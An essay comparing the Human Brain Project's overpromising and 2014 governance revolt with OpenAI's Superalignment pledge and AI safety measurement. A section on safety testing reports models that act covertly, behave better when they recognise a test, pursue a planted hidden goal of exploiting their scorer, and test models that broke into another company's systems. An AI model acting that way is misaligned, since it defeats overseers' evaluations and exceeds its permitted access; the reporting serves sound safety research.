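There is a serious case for promising too much. A dull goal doesn't persuade a hundred laboratories to work together or a finance ministry to pay for ten years. Idan Segev, a neuroscientist who worked with Markram, told Hutton that he had met few visionaries like Markram. Thomas Insel, then head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said that members of Congress always ask what the new idea is, because they don't want to pay for more of the same. The US BRAIN Initiative also used the language of a moonshot, although its new instruments could be delivered one at a time.

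The economist Albert Hirschman went further in 1967, arguing that planners who underestimate a project's difficulties also underestimate their own ability to solve them, so their ignorance gets worthwhile projects started. Flyvbjerg tested this on about 2,000 projects and found that unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in roughly a fifth of them.

Markram preferred to compare his project to the Human Genome Project, the American-led effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. Around 1990, many biologists attacked that project too, because they thought it would be tedious and poor value and feared it would take money from their own grants. It ended in 2003, after 13 years and roughly $3 billion, and few biologists would now wish it undone. Markram took this as a sign that scientists tend to resist large projects at first and support them later.

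The comparison is right about the resistance but not about the goal. The genome is a string of about three billion letters. Its sequencers could say in advance how much of it they would read and how many errors they would allow, and anyone could check the result. When they declared the work finished, about 8 per cent was still missing, and they could say where. They also started with a working method for reading DNA, which Frederick Sanger had published in 1977, and mainly had to make it faster and cheaper. The HBP had no agreed description of a finished brain model and no proven way to make one, so people could not agree whether the simulation was succeeding.

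Most opponents of the genome project thought that it could be done but wasn't worth the money, whereas many of the HBP's critics thought that the simulation could not be done in the time, or that it would explain nothing about thought or memory even if it ran. Fierce early criticism is also poor evidence of later success, because failed projects attract it too, but nobody cites them as precedents.

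The genome project did oversell its medical benefits. In 2000 President Clinton said it would transform the treatment of most human diseases, but medicine has advanced far more slowly. The public forgave the unmet medical promises partly because the scientists had kept their technical promise on time. The HBP missed its headline goal and had no equally clear achievement to make up for it.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

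OpenAI made a promise of this kind about AI safety in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of getting AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the work, which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike would lead.

The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. AI systems would help people judge answers they could not judge alone. Other tools would search the models for dangerous behaviour, and researchers would deliberately train some models to misbehave to test whether the tools caught them.

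OpenAI was more careful than Markram. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed. It also said that solving the problem would include producing evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community. That standard is vague, but it is clearer than any the HBP had for a simulated brain.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its computing budget. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg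 Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported OpenAI's position that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not be isolated. That reason has some merit, but the move did not provide the computing power the team had lacked.

Nobody had defined the 20 per cent, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. Even on the generous reading, the pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been under 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two. The Flagships' billion, only half of which was guaranteed, also sounded larger than it was.

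The lesson of the HBP's failure applies only partly to OpenAI. OpenAI had a reason to sound bold, because it was competing for researchers and its Superalignment announcement was also a recruitment notice. But it was not bidding for a grant, and no jury chose its plan over five others. The HBP missed its goal despite getting most of its core money, whereas the Superalignment team lost its computing power to the company's other work, so nobody knows whether its plan could have succeeded with the full amount.

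The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) still described alignment as something that automated research "could help us solve".

### Why forecasts of AI capability have done better

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have a much better record. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported at the time. OpenAI reached the first target on time. Its system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026).

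Outsiders' forecasts of AI progress have often been too cautious. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of difficult school competition problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but a Google model scored 50 per cent. The forecasters earned money for accuracy and had no project to sell, so they lacked the motive to exaggerate that Flyvbjerg describes.

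The older record of capability forecasts is much worse. Hutton's film includes a clip of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently predicting something close to science-fiction robots within 10 or 15 years. Forecasts probably improved because progress came to depend on things companies could buy more of, above all chips. Markram also had more chips every year, but he could not use them to find out how the neurons were connected.

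A forecast that some AI system will pass a test comes true if any one of many developers succeeds, whereas a grant proposal promises that one particular team will succeed. If six independent teams each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent, but the chance for any particular team is still 30 per cent. A public AGI laboratory therefore could not cite the field's record as evidence for its own bid. The field might reach a goal early while the laboratory's own model was late or second-rate, and the laboratory would still have broken its promise.

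Safety promises are harder to keep than promises about capability, because one success is enough to show that a system can do something, but thousands of good answers don't show that it will never do something dangerous. And one company's safe model does little good if a competitor's is unsafe. Promises to solve alignment by a set date therefore look much more like the HBP's promise than like Pachocki's.

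Narrower safety commitments have gone better, at least at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company said it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, after models under test broke into another company's systems and a different model showed strong hacking skills. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). These steps held up training or used more computing, but none depended on a scientific breakthrough.

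OpenAI has also changed the form of its promises. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A promise like this has no deadline to miss. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal included no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. Each developer would therefore judge its own safeguards, much as the bidders in the example judged their own projects.

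The strongest reason to expect safety promises to do better is the automated researcher, which was the core of the 2023 plan and is now due in March 2028. If AI can do alignment research, progress on safety may start to follow the capability record. I expect this to work best where researchers can score the results, such as in finding flaws planted in a model. It will help less with the final judgement that a very capable system is safe, since OpenAI said in 2023 that people would not be able to supervise such systems reliably.

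A public safety project would have an incentive to overpromise as soon as it had to compete for its budget. A bid to solve alignment in five years will sound better to a mixed jury than a bid to make three kinds of test more reliable, and the jury will have little basis for discounting the bigger promise. SPRIND's staged payments in Germany deal with this problem better than the Flagship contest did. In the example, they are a way to reduce the error from 30 towards 10. They would work for a safety project only if bidders had to name something the judges could inspect after the first year.

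## Why nobody could tell whether brain simulation was succeeding

In October 2015, ten years after the Blue Brain project began, the journal Cell published the project's simulation of a small piece of rat brain. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether the results were progress, because nobody had settled beforehand what a successful simulation would have to do.

### Building a piece of brain from its parts

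The piece came from the area of cortex that handles touch from a young rat's hind leg. It measured 0.29 cubic millimetres, about the size of a coarse grain of sand, and held about 31,000 neurons. Nobody could measure every cell and connection in it. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, therefore measured a sample and filled in the rest by rule:

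1. **Sample the neurons.** The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain and stained them. In 2,052 of them the stain was good enough to identify the type of cell, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions.
2. **Classify them.** The neurons fell into 55 types by shape. Adding the way each type fires gave 207.
3. **Fill the block.** Software placed neurons in each layer at the densities found in real tissue. It made slightly altered copies of the traced cells, since 1,009 shapes were too few for 31,000 neurons.
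4. **Infer the connections.** The software found the places where one neuron's axon came close to another neuron's branches. It then discarded candidates until the number of synapses matched measurements from tissue. This left about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses.
5. **Add the electricity.** The team adjusted each model neuron's ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out, until it fired like the recorded cells. They kept some recordings back to check the fit.
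6. **Run it and compare.** A supercomputer simulated the whole block, and the team repeated in software the experiments that other laboratories had done on slices and live animals.

The wiring was therefore mostly a prediction. The 55 types form 3,025 possible pairs of sending and receiving types, and experimenters had never studied a large share of them.

The simulation matched several findings that nobody had tuned it to match. Neurons in a living cortex often fire independently even when they share inputs. Theorists had suggested that this happens because excitation and inhibition rise together and cancel out, and the same thing happened in the model. The model's neurons could also switch abruptly between firing in step and firing separately.

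The model did not reproduce UP and DOWN states, in which the cortex alternates between activity and near silence, as in deep sleep. Markram and colleagues suspected that these states required signals from other brain regions, or chemical influences, that the model lacked. They may well be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any failure in a model of an isolated block of tissue.

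The successes were just as hard to interpret. The simulation used data from infant rats, yet it reproduced findings from adult animals, some of other species. Markram and colleagues concluded that these findings reflect basic properties of the cortex. But an effect that appears across ages and species may also appear in a model without most of the biological detail, in which case the detail doesn't explain it. Christof Koch and Michael Buice, of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, raised a similar doubt in a review in *Cell*. According to *How Blue is the Sky?*, they argued that some of the main predictions depended on simple equations for how synapses release their chemicals, and that much of the rest of the model was probably irrelevant to those predictions.

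### Larger models and the end of the project

Blue Brain then built larger models. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024) modelled one whole region of the hippocampus. In January 2026, a year after the project closed, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) described a cortex model with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, about 140 times the size of the 2015 model. It reproduced five published laboratory experiments with a single group of settings, but the team had used two of them to calibrate it.

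A model with so many parts can be adjusted until it gives the right answer. To guard against this, once Isbister and colleagues had set a value from data on single cells or synapses, they never changed it to improve the network's behaviour. That left ten adjustable numbers. Nine set the strength of the input from the rest of the brain to different groups of neurons, and one set how noisy that input was.

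The rule is a good answer to the charge of tuning, but those ten numbers had to compensate for a lot that was missing from the model. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, a study that used part of the model, explains that the neurons lacked most of their synapses because these would have come from regions outside the model. The researchers injected random noise in place of the missing signals.

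Isbister and colleagues also tried a second wiring, based on an electron-microscope map of mouse cortex in which inhibitory neurons connected more selectively than the original rules assumed. With the new wiring, these neurons needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates, and responses to a stimulus grew in the upper layers and shrank in the deeper ones. The original model had therefore passed its tests despite this error in its wiring.

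When it closed, Blue Brain listed 70 million modelled neurons, 88 billion synapses and more than 280 papers and preprints in its *Press Resources*. In its closing statement, the project claimed success in four "great challenges": organising the world's brain data, writing algorithms to model neurons and synapses, writing the supercomputer software, and working out how to do experiments in simulation. All four concern what the team could build, and the project set no test of what a finished mouse brain simulation would have to do, such as learn its way through a maze. According to the statement, the models represent an average mouse, with simplified versions of the less familiar regions.

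The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit foundation, took over in 2025 and offers scientists virtual laboratories for building and running such models. It inherited tools that other researchers can use, which is an achievement even if the simulations never explain how a brain thinks.

### The dispute over bottom-up simulation

The engineers who planned the moon landings already knew the laws of physics and could work out which details mattered. Bernard points out in *The Beauty and the Beast* (2021) that neuroscience has no comparable theory of the brain. Without one, a modeller can't tell whether a simulation can safely leave out the chemistry inside a synapse, or the glia, the brain's main type of cell besides neurons. Frégnac wrote in 2023 that scientists still hadn't decided whether electrical pulses alone were enough for a useful simulation.

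Koch and Buice proposed a practical way round this. A trained observer would compare recordings from a brain with recordings from a simulation, and modellers would add a mechanism only if the observer could see the difference it made. But several combinations of excitation and inhibition can produce exactly the same pulses, so a simulation could pass this test and still work differently from the brain.

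Bernard had a related problem in his first research project, a computer model of the cerebellum. He found that he could make it behave however he liked by changing its parameters. Viktor Jirsa, who led part of the HBP's later research, explains in *Say What Was Not Said* (2021) that different parameter settings can support the same function in real brains, so there is no single correct set to find.

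This means averages can mislead. Suppose a circuit works only when the strengths of two currents multiply to 16. One animal has strengths of 2 and 8, another has 8 and 2, and both circuits work. A modeller who averages the two animals gets 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so the modelled circuit fails even though both averages are accurate. Bernard, drawing on his colleagues' commentaries, puts the chance of assembling a working brain from measurements of different animals at close to zero. Jirsa is more hopeful and thinks modellers should include the whole range of working combinations, a range that may also explain how brains withstand injury.

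The simulation also had no task to learn. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, said that the HBP's planners had "no clue how to get a large system like that to learn", according to Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy. That autumn he and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network of very crude artificial neurons. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Their network had little in common with a real brain, but anyone could judge whether it worked from its error rate.

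Jirsa doubts that behaviour would make a good test for a simulated human brain, because scientists can't yet define human behaviour precisely enough. He thinks it might work for simple invertebrates with fixed reflexes. A medical use can also provide a test. Jirsa and his colleagues built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, without simulating single cells, to help plan surgery. A large clinical trial was designed to test whether the models could predict and improve the results.

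### What Markram and Destexhe replied

One of Markram's answers was that modellers have to put the detail in before they can find out which parts of it matter. Fan and Markram (2019), in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, write that earlier modellers mostly tried to reproduce one function or disorder at a time. One such model, with 3,560 neurons, produced sleep rhythms and epileptic bursts but left out many cell types and all learning, and its makers hoped for more detailed successors.

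He also said in 2011 that his team was building "a facility to build brain models", more like a telescope than a single finished model. He argued that if a simulation failed, scientists would at least learn that what they had put into it was not enough. The missing UP and DOWN states were useful in this way because they pointed to specific gaps. But scientists can learn only from mismatches they can recognise. Because the whole model didn't have to perform any particular function, the team could keep correcting its parts without ever learning whether the approach was wrong.

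Destexhe defended the bottom-up method itself. He argued that physicists explain solids, liquids and gases from the interactions of molecules, and that neuroscientists have explained decisions, illusions and states such as sleep from networks of simplified neurons. He objected to a critic's comparison of the brain to a watch, which nobody can rebuild without all its parts. He agreed that some parts of the brain are unknown, but said this doesn't make the approach wrong.

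This argument strongly supports simulation but only weakly supports Blue Brain's level of detail, since his successful examples leave most of the detail out. Physicists also have a theory of when they can treat molecules as interchangeable. Frégnac doubts that neurons are interchangeable, because the differences between them may carry information.

### The microprocessor test

The dispute is hard to settle by studying a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, which gave the researchers the equivalent of a perfect connectome. A simulation of the chip could run Donkey Kong, Space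 Invaders and Pitfall, and the researchers treated these games as its behaviours.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Each transistor does a small piece of general work, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game needs at startup and another doesn't. A careless researcher might have wrongly concluded from these results that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

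An analysis of the wiring diagram did no better, sorting the transistors into several types although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording also examined the activity of single transistors and of the whole chip. They found patterns much like those in brain data, but no method showed them what computer science students learn, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

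The chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers designed it to run any program, so its parts specialise less than brain regions do. But it was also easier to analyse, with far fewer parts, no randomness and no missing data.

The study supports part of Markram's case too. The wiring diagram made a perfect simulation possible because engineers already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. Nobody knows this for every neuron. The researchers could also tell that their simulation worked, since it played the games. Even so, the methods they tried didn't explain how the chip computed.

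### Brain emulation in 2026

Fruit flies come closest to Jirsa's exception. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, demonstrated a simulated fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The software follows the wiring of a real fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and controls a body in a physics simulator. Each model neuron is very simple. It adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when the total passes a threshold.

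Nexithon Technologies puts the accuracy of the simulated fly's behaviour at 91 per cent. That figure depends on what counts as a correct movement, but researchers can at least define one for grooming an antenna. The simulated fly can't form memories, because the strength of its synapses never changes. A larger map followed in September, covering 166,700 neurons in a male fly's central nervous system.

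The fly simulation combines measured wiring with crude neurons, whereas Blue Brain's simulation of rat cortex had elaborate neurons and inferred wiring. The fly simulation still produces recognisable behaviour, which suggests that wiring matters more than the detailed shape and chemistry of each cell, at least for a fly's built-in routines. Wiring may not be enough for other animals. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, but for decades afterwards nobody could reproduce its full behaviour, partly because the map didn't give the strengths of the connections.

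A new Stanford University project plans to train an AI model of the brain, without modelling individual neurons, on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). In the first of ten rounds of experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or would be useful to science.

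| Model | Size | Source of the wiring | What researchers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram and colleagues, 2015 | About 31,000 neurons | Mostly inferred by rule | Electrical activity |
| Isbister and colleagues, 2026 | 4.2 million neurons | Mostly inferred by rule | Electrical activity, including responses to stimuli |
| Eon Systems' fly, 2026 | 139,255 neurons | Measured in a real fly | Walking and grooming |
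| Stanford's model, planned | No individual neurons | None; learned from scans | Predictions of new scans |

Stanford's team will be able to hold back some scans, have the model predict them and measure the error. That should quickly show whether the model predicts brain activity, though accurate predictions wouldn't explain why the brain produces that activity.

### Why weak AI models are easy to spot

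AI developers already work this way. While a language model trains, they track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The loss falls predictably as they use more computing power, roughly following L = aC^(−b) + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing power and c is the loss that more computing power can't remove. Developers estimate a, b and c from small models and then predict the loss of a large one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If the loss in a public laboratory's training run rose well above the predicted curve, the laboratory could know within weeks that something was wrong.

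A low loss doesn't guarantee a useful model, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or agreed scoring. Companies can game these, but rarely for long. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but it had entered a special version tuned for conversation. Within about a week, the released version was also on the leaderboard, in 32nd place. Meta then postponed the largest model in the series and reorganised its AI division that summer. Blue Brain never had a result that clear in its 19 years.

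METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. In March 2025 it put the best model at just under an hour and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but with a range from 6 to 98 hours, because it had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Measurement is less precise for the most capable models, but it would still be good enough to show a public laboratory that its own model was a year behind.

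Early test results are less reliable for judging a laboratory that tries something new. Europe's EFAI wants to look beyond large language models, and a promising alternative may score badly for years before it overtakes them, just as neural networks once trailed other methods. The laboratory would know that its current models were weak but not whether its idea was wrong, and its managers could use that uncertainty to excuse poor results. It would help to agree at the start on a small task where the new method should beat the old one if the idea is right.

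### Why safety is harder to measure

Good behaviour in tests limits how often a model is likely to do something dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is safe. Suppose testers try a model in n situations and see no dangerous act. If the true rate of such acts is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. Even then, a service that handles a billion requests a day could produce up to a thousand dangerous acts daily.

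Even this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from their users. Across their tests, the rate of covert acts by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert acts, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement would last outside the tests.

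The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts and published in February 2026, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which made testing before release less reliable. A trustworthy model and one that behaves well only when it detects a test can give identical answers. Koch and Buice's observer has the same problem, because different combinations of excitation and inhibition can produce identical pulses.

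A safety project is therefore more like brain simulation than a project to build capable systems is. It could publish hundreds of sound papers and improve many partial tests, and outsiders would still disagree about whether a very capable system was safe.

Full access to a model's internal numbers may not settle the argument, since Jonas and Kording also had complete data on their chip. But researchers could use their approach to measure progress, by trying the methods on a system where somebody already knows the answer.

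Anthropic did this in March 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

A public safety project could build a large collection of models with planted flaws, keep the flaws secret and report each year what share of them its methods found. That would give SPRIND, or any other funder that pays in stages, something to inspect after the first year. A high score wouldn't prove that the methods could find flaws that arise by themselves in much more capable models, because those may look nothing like the planted ones. A low score would be easier to interpret, since methods that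 miss planted flaws are unlikely to find unknown ones.

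## Who held power in the Human Brain Project, and the revolt of 2014

The HBP's supporters and critics had no agreed test for the brain simulation, so they could not settle their argument with results and fought instead over who decided what the project would fund. Three scientists made most of those decisions in the project's first year.

### Three directors and one university

Henry Markram, Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier formed the HBP's executive committee. Markram coordinated the project from EPFL. Frackowiak, who directed clinical neuroscience at Lausanne's university hospital, co-led the medical research. Meier, a physicist at Heidelberg University, ran the computing and robotics. The project also had a larger board of directors and several advisory boards.

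EPFL handled the Commission's money for the other partners while also running Blue Brain. Frackowiak was an EPFL professor too, according to Frégnac, so two of the three directors worked for the university that handled the funds. Frégnac adds that no other European institution with similar experience had volunteered to handle them. The project began by filling 52 well-paid administrative posts, which he thinks was far too many.

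The mediators who later examined the HBP found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, which divided the money among 112 institutions. Several board members, including Markram, benefited from their own funding decisions. Stefan Theil wrote in Scientific American that Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards he reported to. Markram could therefore propose a line of research, help set its budget, receive the money and sit with the advisers who assessed the results.

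Some overlap is hard to avoid, because the scientists who know enough to run a project usually want to work in it. The Graphene Flagship put all its subproject leaders on its executive board, and presumably they had budgets to protect. But no three of them could decide for everyone else. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) asked why the Commission had given one university and three investigators nearly all the power over the HBP, when even grants of a few tens of thousands of euros usually come with strict oversight.

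In July 2014, Thomas Skordas, who headed the Commission's Flagships programme, said that the Commission monitored the projects closely and could intervene if necessary. He promised a policy document on governance within a few months, according to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, but the HBP's critics were no longer willing to wait.

### The critics who left

Theorists were the first to leave. In 2011, while the HBP's planners were writing its scientific roadmap, Markram fell out with researchers from Germany's Bernstein centres for computational neuroscience and the Gatsby unit in London. Frégnac recalls that both groups withdrew before the grant began. Germany had spent more than €200 million on the Bernstein network, so the HBP lost some of Europe's best-organised specialists in the theory of brain circuits.

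The next break was over cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought, emotion and decisions. Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist who had just won the Brain Prize, led this part of the HBP. In early 2014, while planning the second phase, the three directors decided to remove his part from the Core Project. The board voted in March at a meeting in Paris that Destexhe hosted. He recalls that most of the HBP's neuroscientists supported Dehaene and that nearly half the project opposed the cut, but the three directors forced it through. Seven years later he still found their reasons unclear.

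Frégnac writes that the directors cut spending on experiments in favour of supercomputing, databases and neuromorphic hardware. Meier had spent years developing neuromorphic hardware, and Markram's simulations needed the supercomputers and databases. The directors were favouring their own fields, though they may have believed this was best for the project. They did not need approval from anyone without a stake in the outcome.

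Dehaene withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. He told Nature that the HBP lacked "transparent democratic reviewing" and that there had been no need to rewrite the project within months of its launch. All 18 principal investigators in his subproject, including Dehaene, resigned. Frégnac and Laurent feared that some partners had never seen the 180-page draft of the next agreement with the Commission.

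None of these departures made the directors change course. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who had also withdrawn, complained that they had "gotten rid of anyone who objected". The economist Albert Hirschman argued in a 1970 book that when the most demanding members of an organisation leave instead of protesting, those who remain are less likely to push for improvements. Each resignation from the HBP likewise made the project easier for its directors to run.

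### The open letter of 7 July

Mainen and others then organised a protest letter, which went to the European Commission on 7 July 2014. Mainen told BBC News in *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project* that collecting 150 signatures took three days and was "absolutely trivial". Nature reported 154 signatories, although the published list has 156 names. The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn.

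The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) said that the HBP was "not on course" and criticised its narrow approach, its governance and the loss of so many partners. The Commission was about to review the first phase and decide on the second. The signatories asked it to appoint respected neuroscientists with no role in the HBP as reviewers, publish their names and findings, and let them make binding recommendations on the budget and every subproject. The full list of demands, which appears with a repost of Marcus (2014), *The Trouble With Brain Science*, also called for the reviewers to design a fair process for choosing outside partners, and for at least one of them to stay on as the core of an external steering committee.

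If the Commission couldn't arrange such a review, the signatories wanted it to give the HBP's money to neuroscientists through ordinary competitive grants. If it did neither, they said they would not apply for Partnering Projects, the part of the HBP that national governments were supposed to fund, and would urge their colleagues not to apply either.

Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reports that the number of signatures reached 517 within three days. It eventually passed 800. The growth made headlines, but the boycott gained less than these figures suggest, because the original signatories were mostly heads of laboratories with data and grants to withhold, while the later ones included students.

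### What the directors replied

Markram told Nature that complaints about transparency were "entirely groundless" and came from a minority of the HBP's participants. He told the BBC that cognitive neuroscience and its leader, Dehaene, were still in the project. That was true only of the first phase, since Dehaene had already withdrawn from the second.

Frackowiak dismissed many of the complaints as "irrational sniping" by people who were ill-informed or wanted the money for themselves, according to The Guardian's *Scientists threaten to boycott €1.2bn Human Brain Project* (2014). Markram hinted at a similar motive. The HBP had accepted about 5 per cent of the 400 applications to its open calls, and some of the roughly 380 rejected applicants may well have signed out of resentment. But that couldn't explain why Dehaene gave up the subproject he had led.

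Markram's better argument was that spending the money on ordinary grants would achieve little. He told the BBC that neuroscientists were already publishing 100,000 papers a year, and that another €50 million would add perhaps 200 to 500. He said the field lacked a plan for using the data it already had. This was a fair case for a shared computing platform, but it didn't justify giving three people control of the platform or building it without the cognitive scientists who might use it.

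He also said that the HBP was "a computing project" and that its money "doesn't even come from neuroscience". Mainen replied that the HBP's backers had sold it to the public as neuroscience, and that the Partnering Projects would draw mostly on national science budgets. Both were right about part of the money, because the Commission's half came from its information technology programme, while the other half would have to come from the budgets that paid for neuroscience.

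In a gentler official reply, the HBP's members said they were "saddened" by the letter but recognised that the signatories had important concerns, and invited them to a direct scientific exchange, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. Markram told Science|Business that some of the concerns were valid. The week before the letter, the HBP's advisory boards had proposed that the board elect its chair and the executive committee, limit the committee's terms to three years, and choose a chair who didn't lead a subproject. Markram agreed to all three changes. Mainen thought the changes didn't go far enough, because the rest of Europe's neuroscientists would still have no say.

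The Commission answered on 18 July. Robert Madelin, its senior official for digital policy, said he was confident that the coming evaluation would deal with the objections. The Commission defended the HBP's right to choose its own research but agreed to examine its management, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

That autumn, the HBP's reviewers recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back and revising the governance. Around the same time, Markram told about 400 HBP participants in Heidelberg that the project had met 90 per cent of its first-year targets, as Swissinfo reported in *Europe’s brain project is ‘back on track’*. The targets measured the subprojects' output, so a project could meet most of them even while a large part of its field opposed how it was run.

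### The mediation report

In September 2014 Philippe Gillet of EPFL became president of the HBP's board. The following month the board appointed Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, as mediator. He assembled a committee of 27 scientists and was supposed to report by the end of the year.

Marquardt's committee finished its mediation report in March 2015. The expert assessment the Commission published in 2024 wrongly dates the report to 2014. Slides the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared for its funders also misdate it, to March 2014, four months before the letter that led to it.

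On 26 February 2015, before the final text was ready, the board voted to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*. A few days later the Commission's own reviewers also called for changes in how the HBP made decisions. The HBP's slides describe the review as positive, with the project ranked as good. Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, read it as a warning that the project had to reform to survive.

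The mediators' report ran to 53 pages and sided with the critics on almost every point. Besides the conflicts of interest, it covered the following:

- **Power.** The HBP should have a new management structure in which a few leading scientists no longer controlled everything.
- **Cognitive neuroscience.** It should return to the core programme, together with systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits of neurons work together.
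- **The simulation.** The HBP should break it into smaller, well-defined computing problems, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), and concentrate on a few brain functions at first.
- **Promises.** It should state its goals more clearly and stop raising unrealistic expectations, which had already cost it scientific credibility.
- **Coordination.** The 13 subprojects still had a long way to go before they formed a single project.

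Two of the committee's 27 members dissented. Some members were already involved in the dispute. Peter Dayan, who directed the Gatsby unit, had signed the open letter, and Andreas Herz was a founder of the Bernstein network. Both belonged to groups that had pulled out before the grant began. Their presence made the committee credible to the protesters, but also made it more likely to agree with them. The findings about Markram's overlapping roles don't depend on the members' sympathies, because they concern who sat on which board. The scientific advice was more a matter of judgement.

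The mediators also found that the project was short of money. According to Research Professional News, they pointed to a smaller EU contribution, a widening set of scientific goals, and national agencies' reluctance to become partners. The critics' success in bringing back cognitive neuroscience widened the goals further but brought no additional money.

### What changed afterwards

The board accepted the report in March. It set up a working group on governance with directors from organisations such as CERN and the European Space Agency, who had experience running large international projects. By September a 22-member board had replaced the executive committee, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015). Markram lost his place in the leadership and stopped attending internal meetings. The new management ordered him not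 to talk to the press, although the project was supposed to become more open.

| What the signatories had asked for | What had happened by the end of 2015 |
|---|---|
| Independent reviewers with public names | The mediators were known, but the Commission kept its own reviewers secret |
| Binding recommendations | The mediators could only advise, but the HBP's board accepted their report |
| A fair process for choosing partners | An open call for cognitive neuroscience, judged by a panel that the EU organised |
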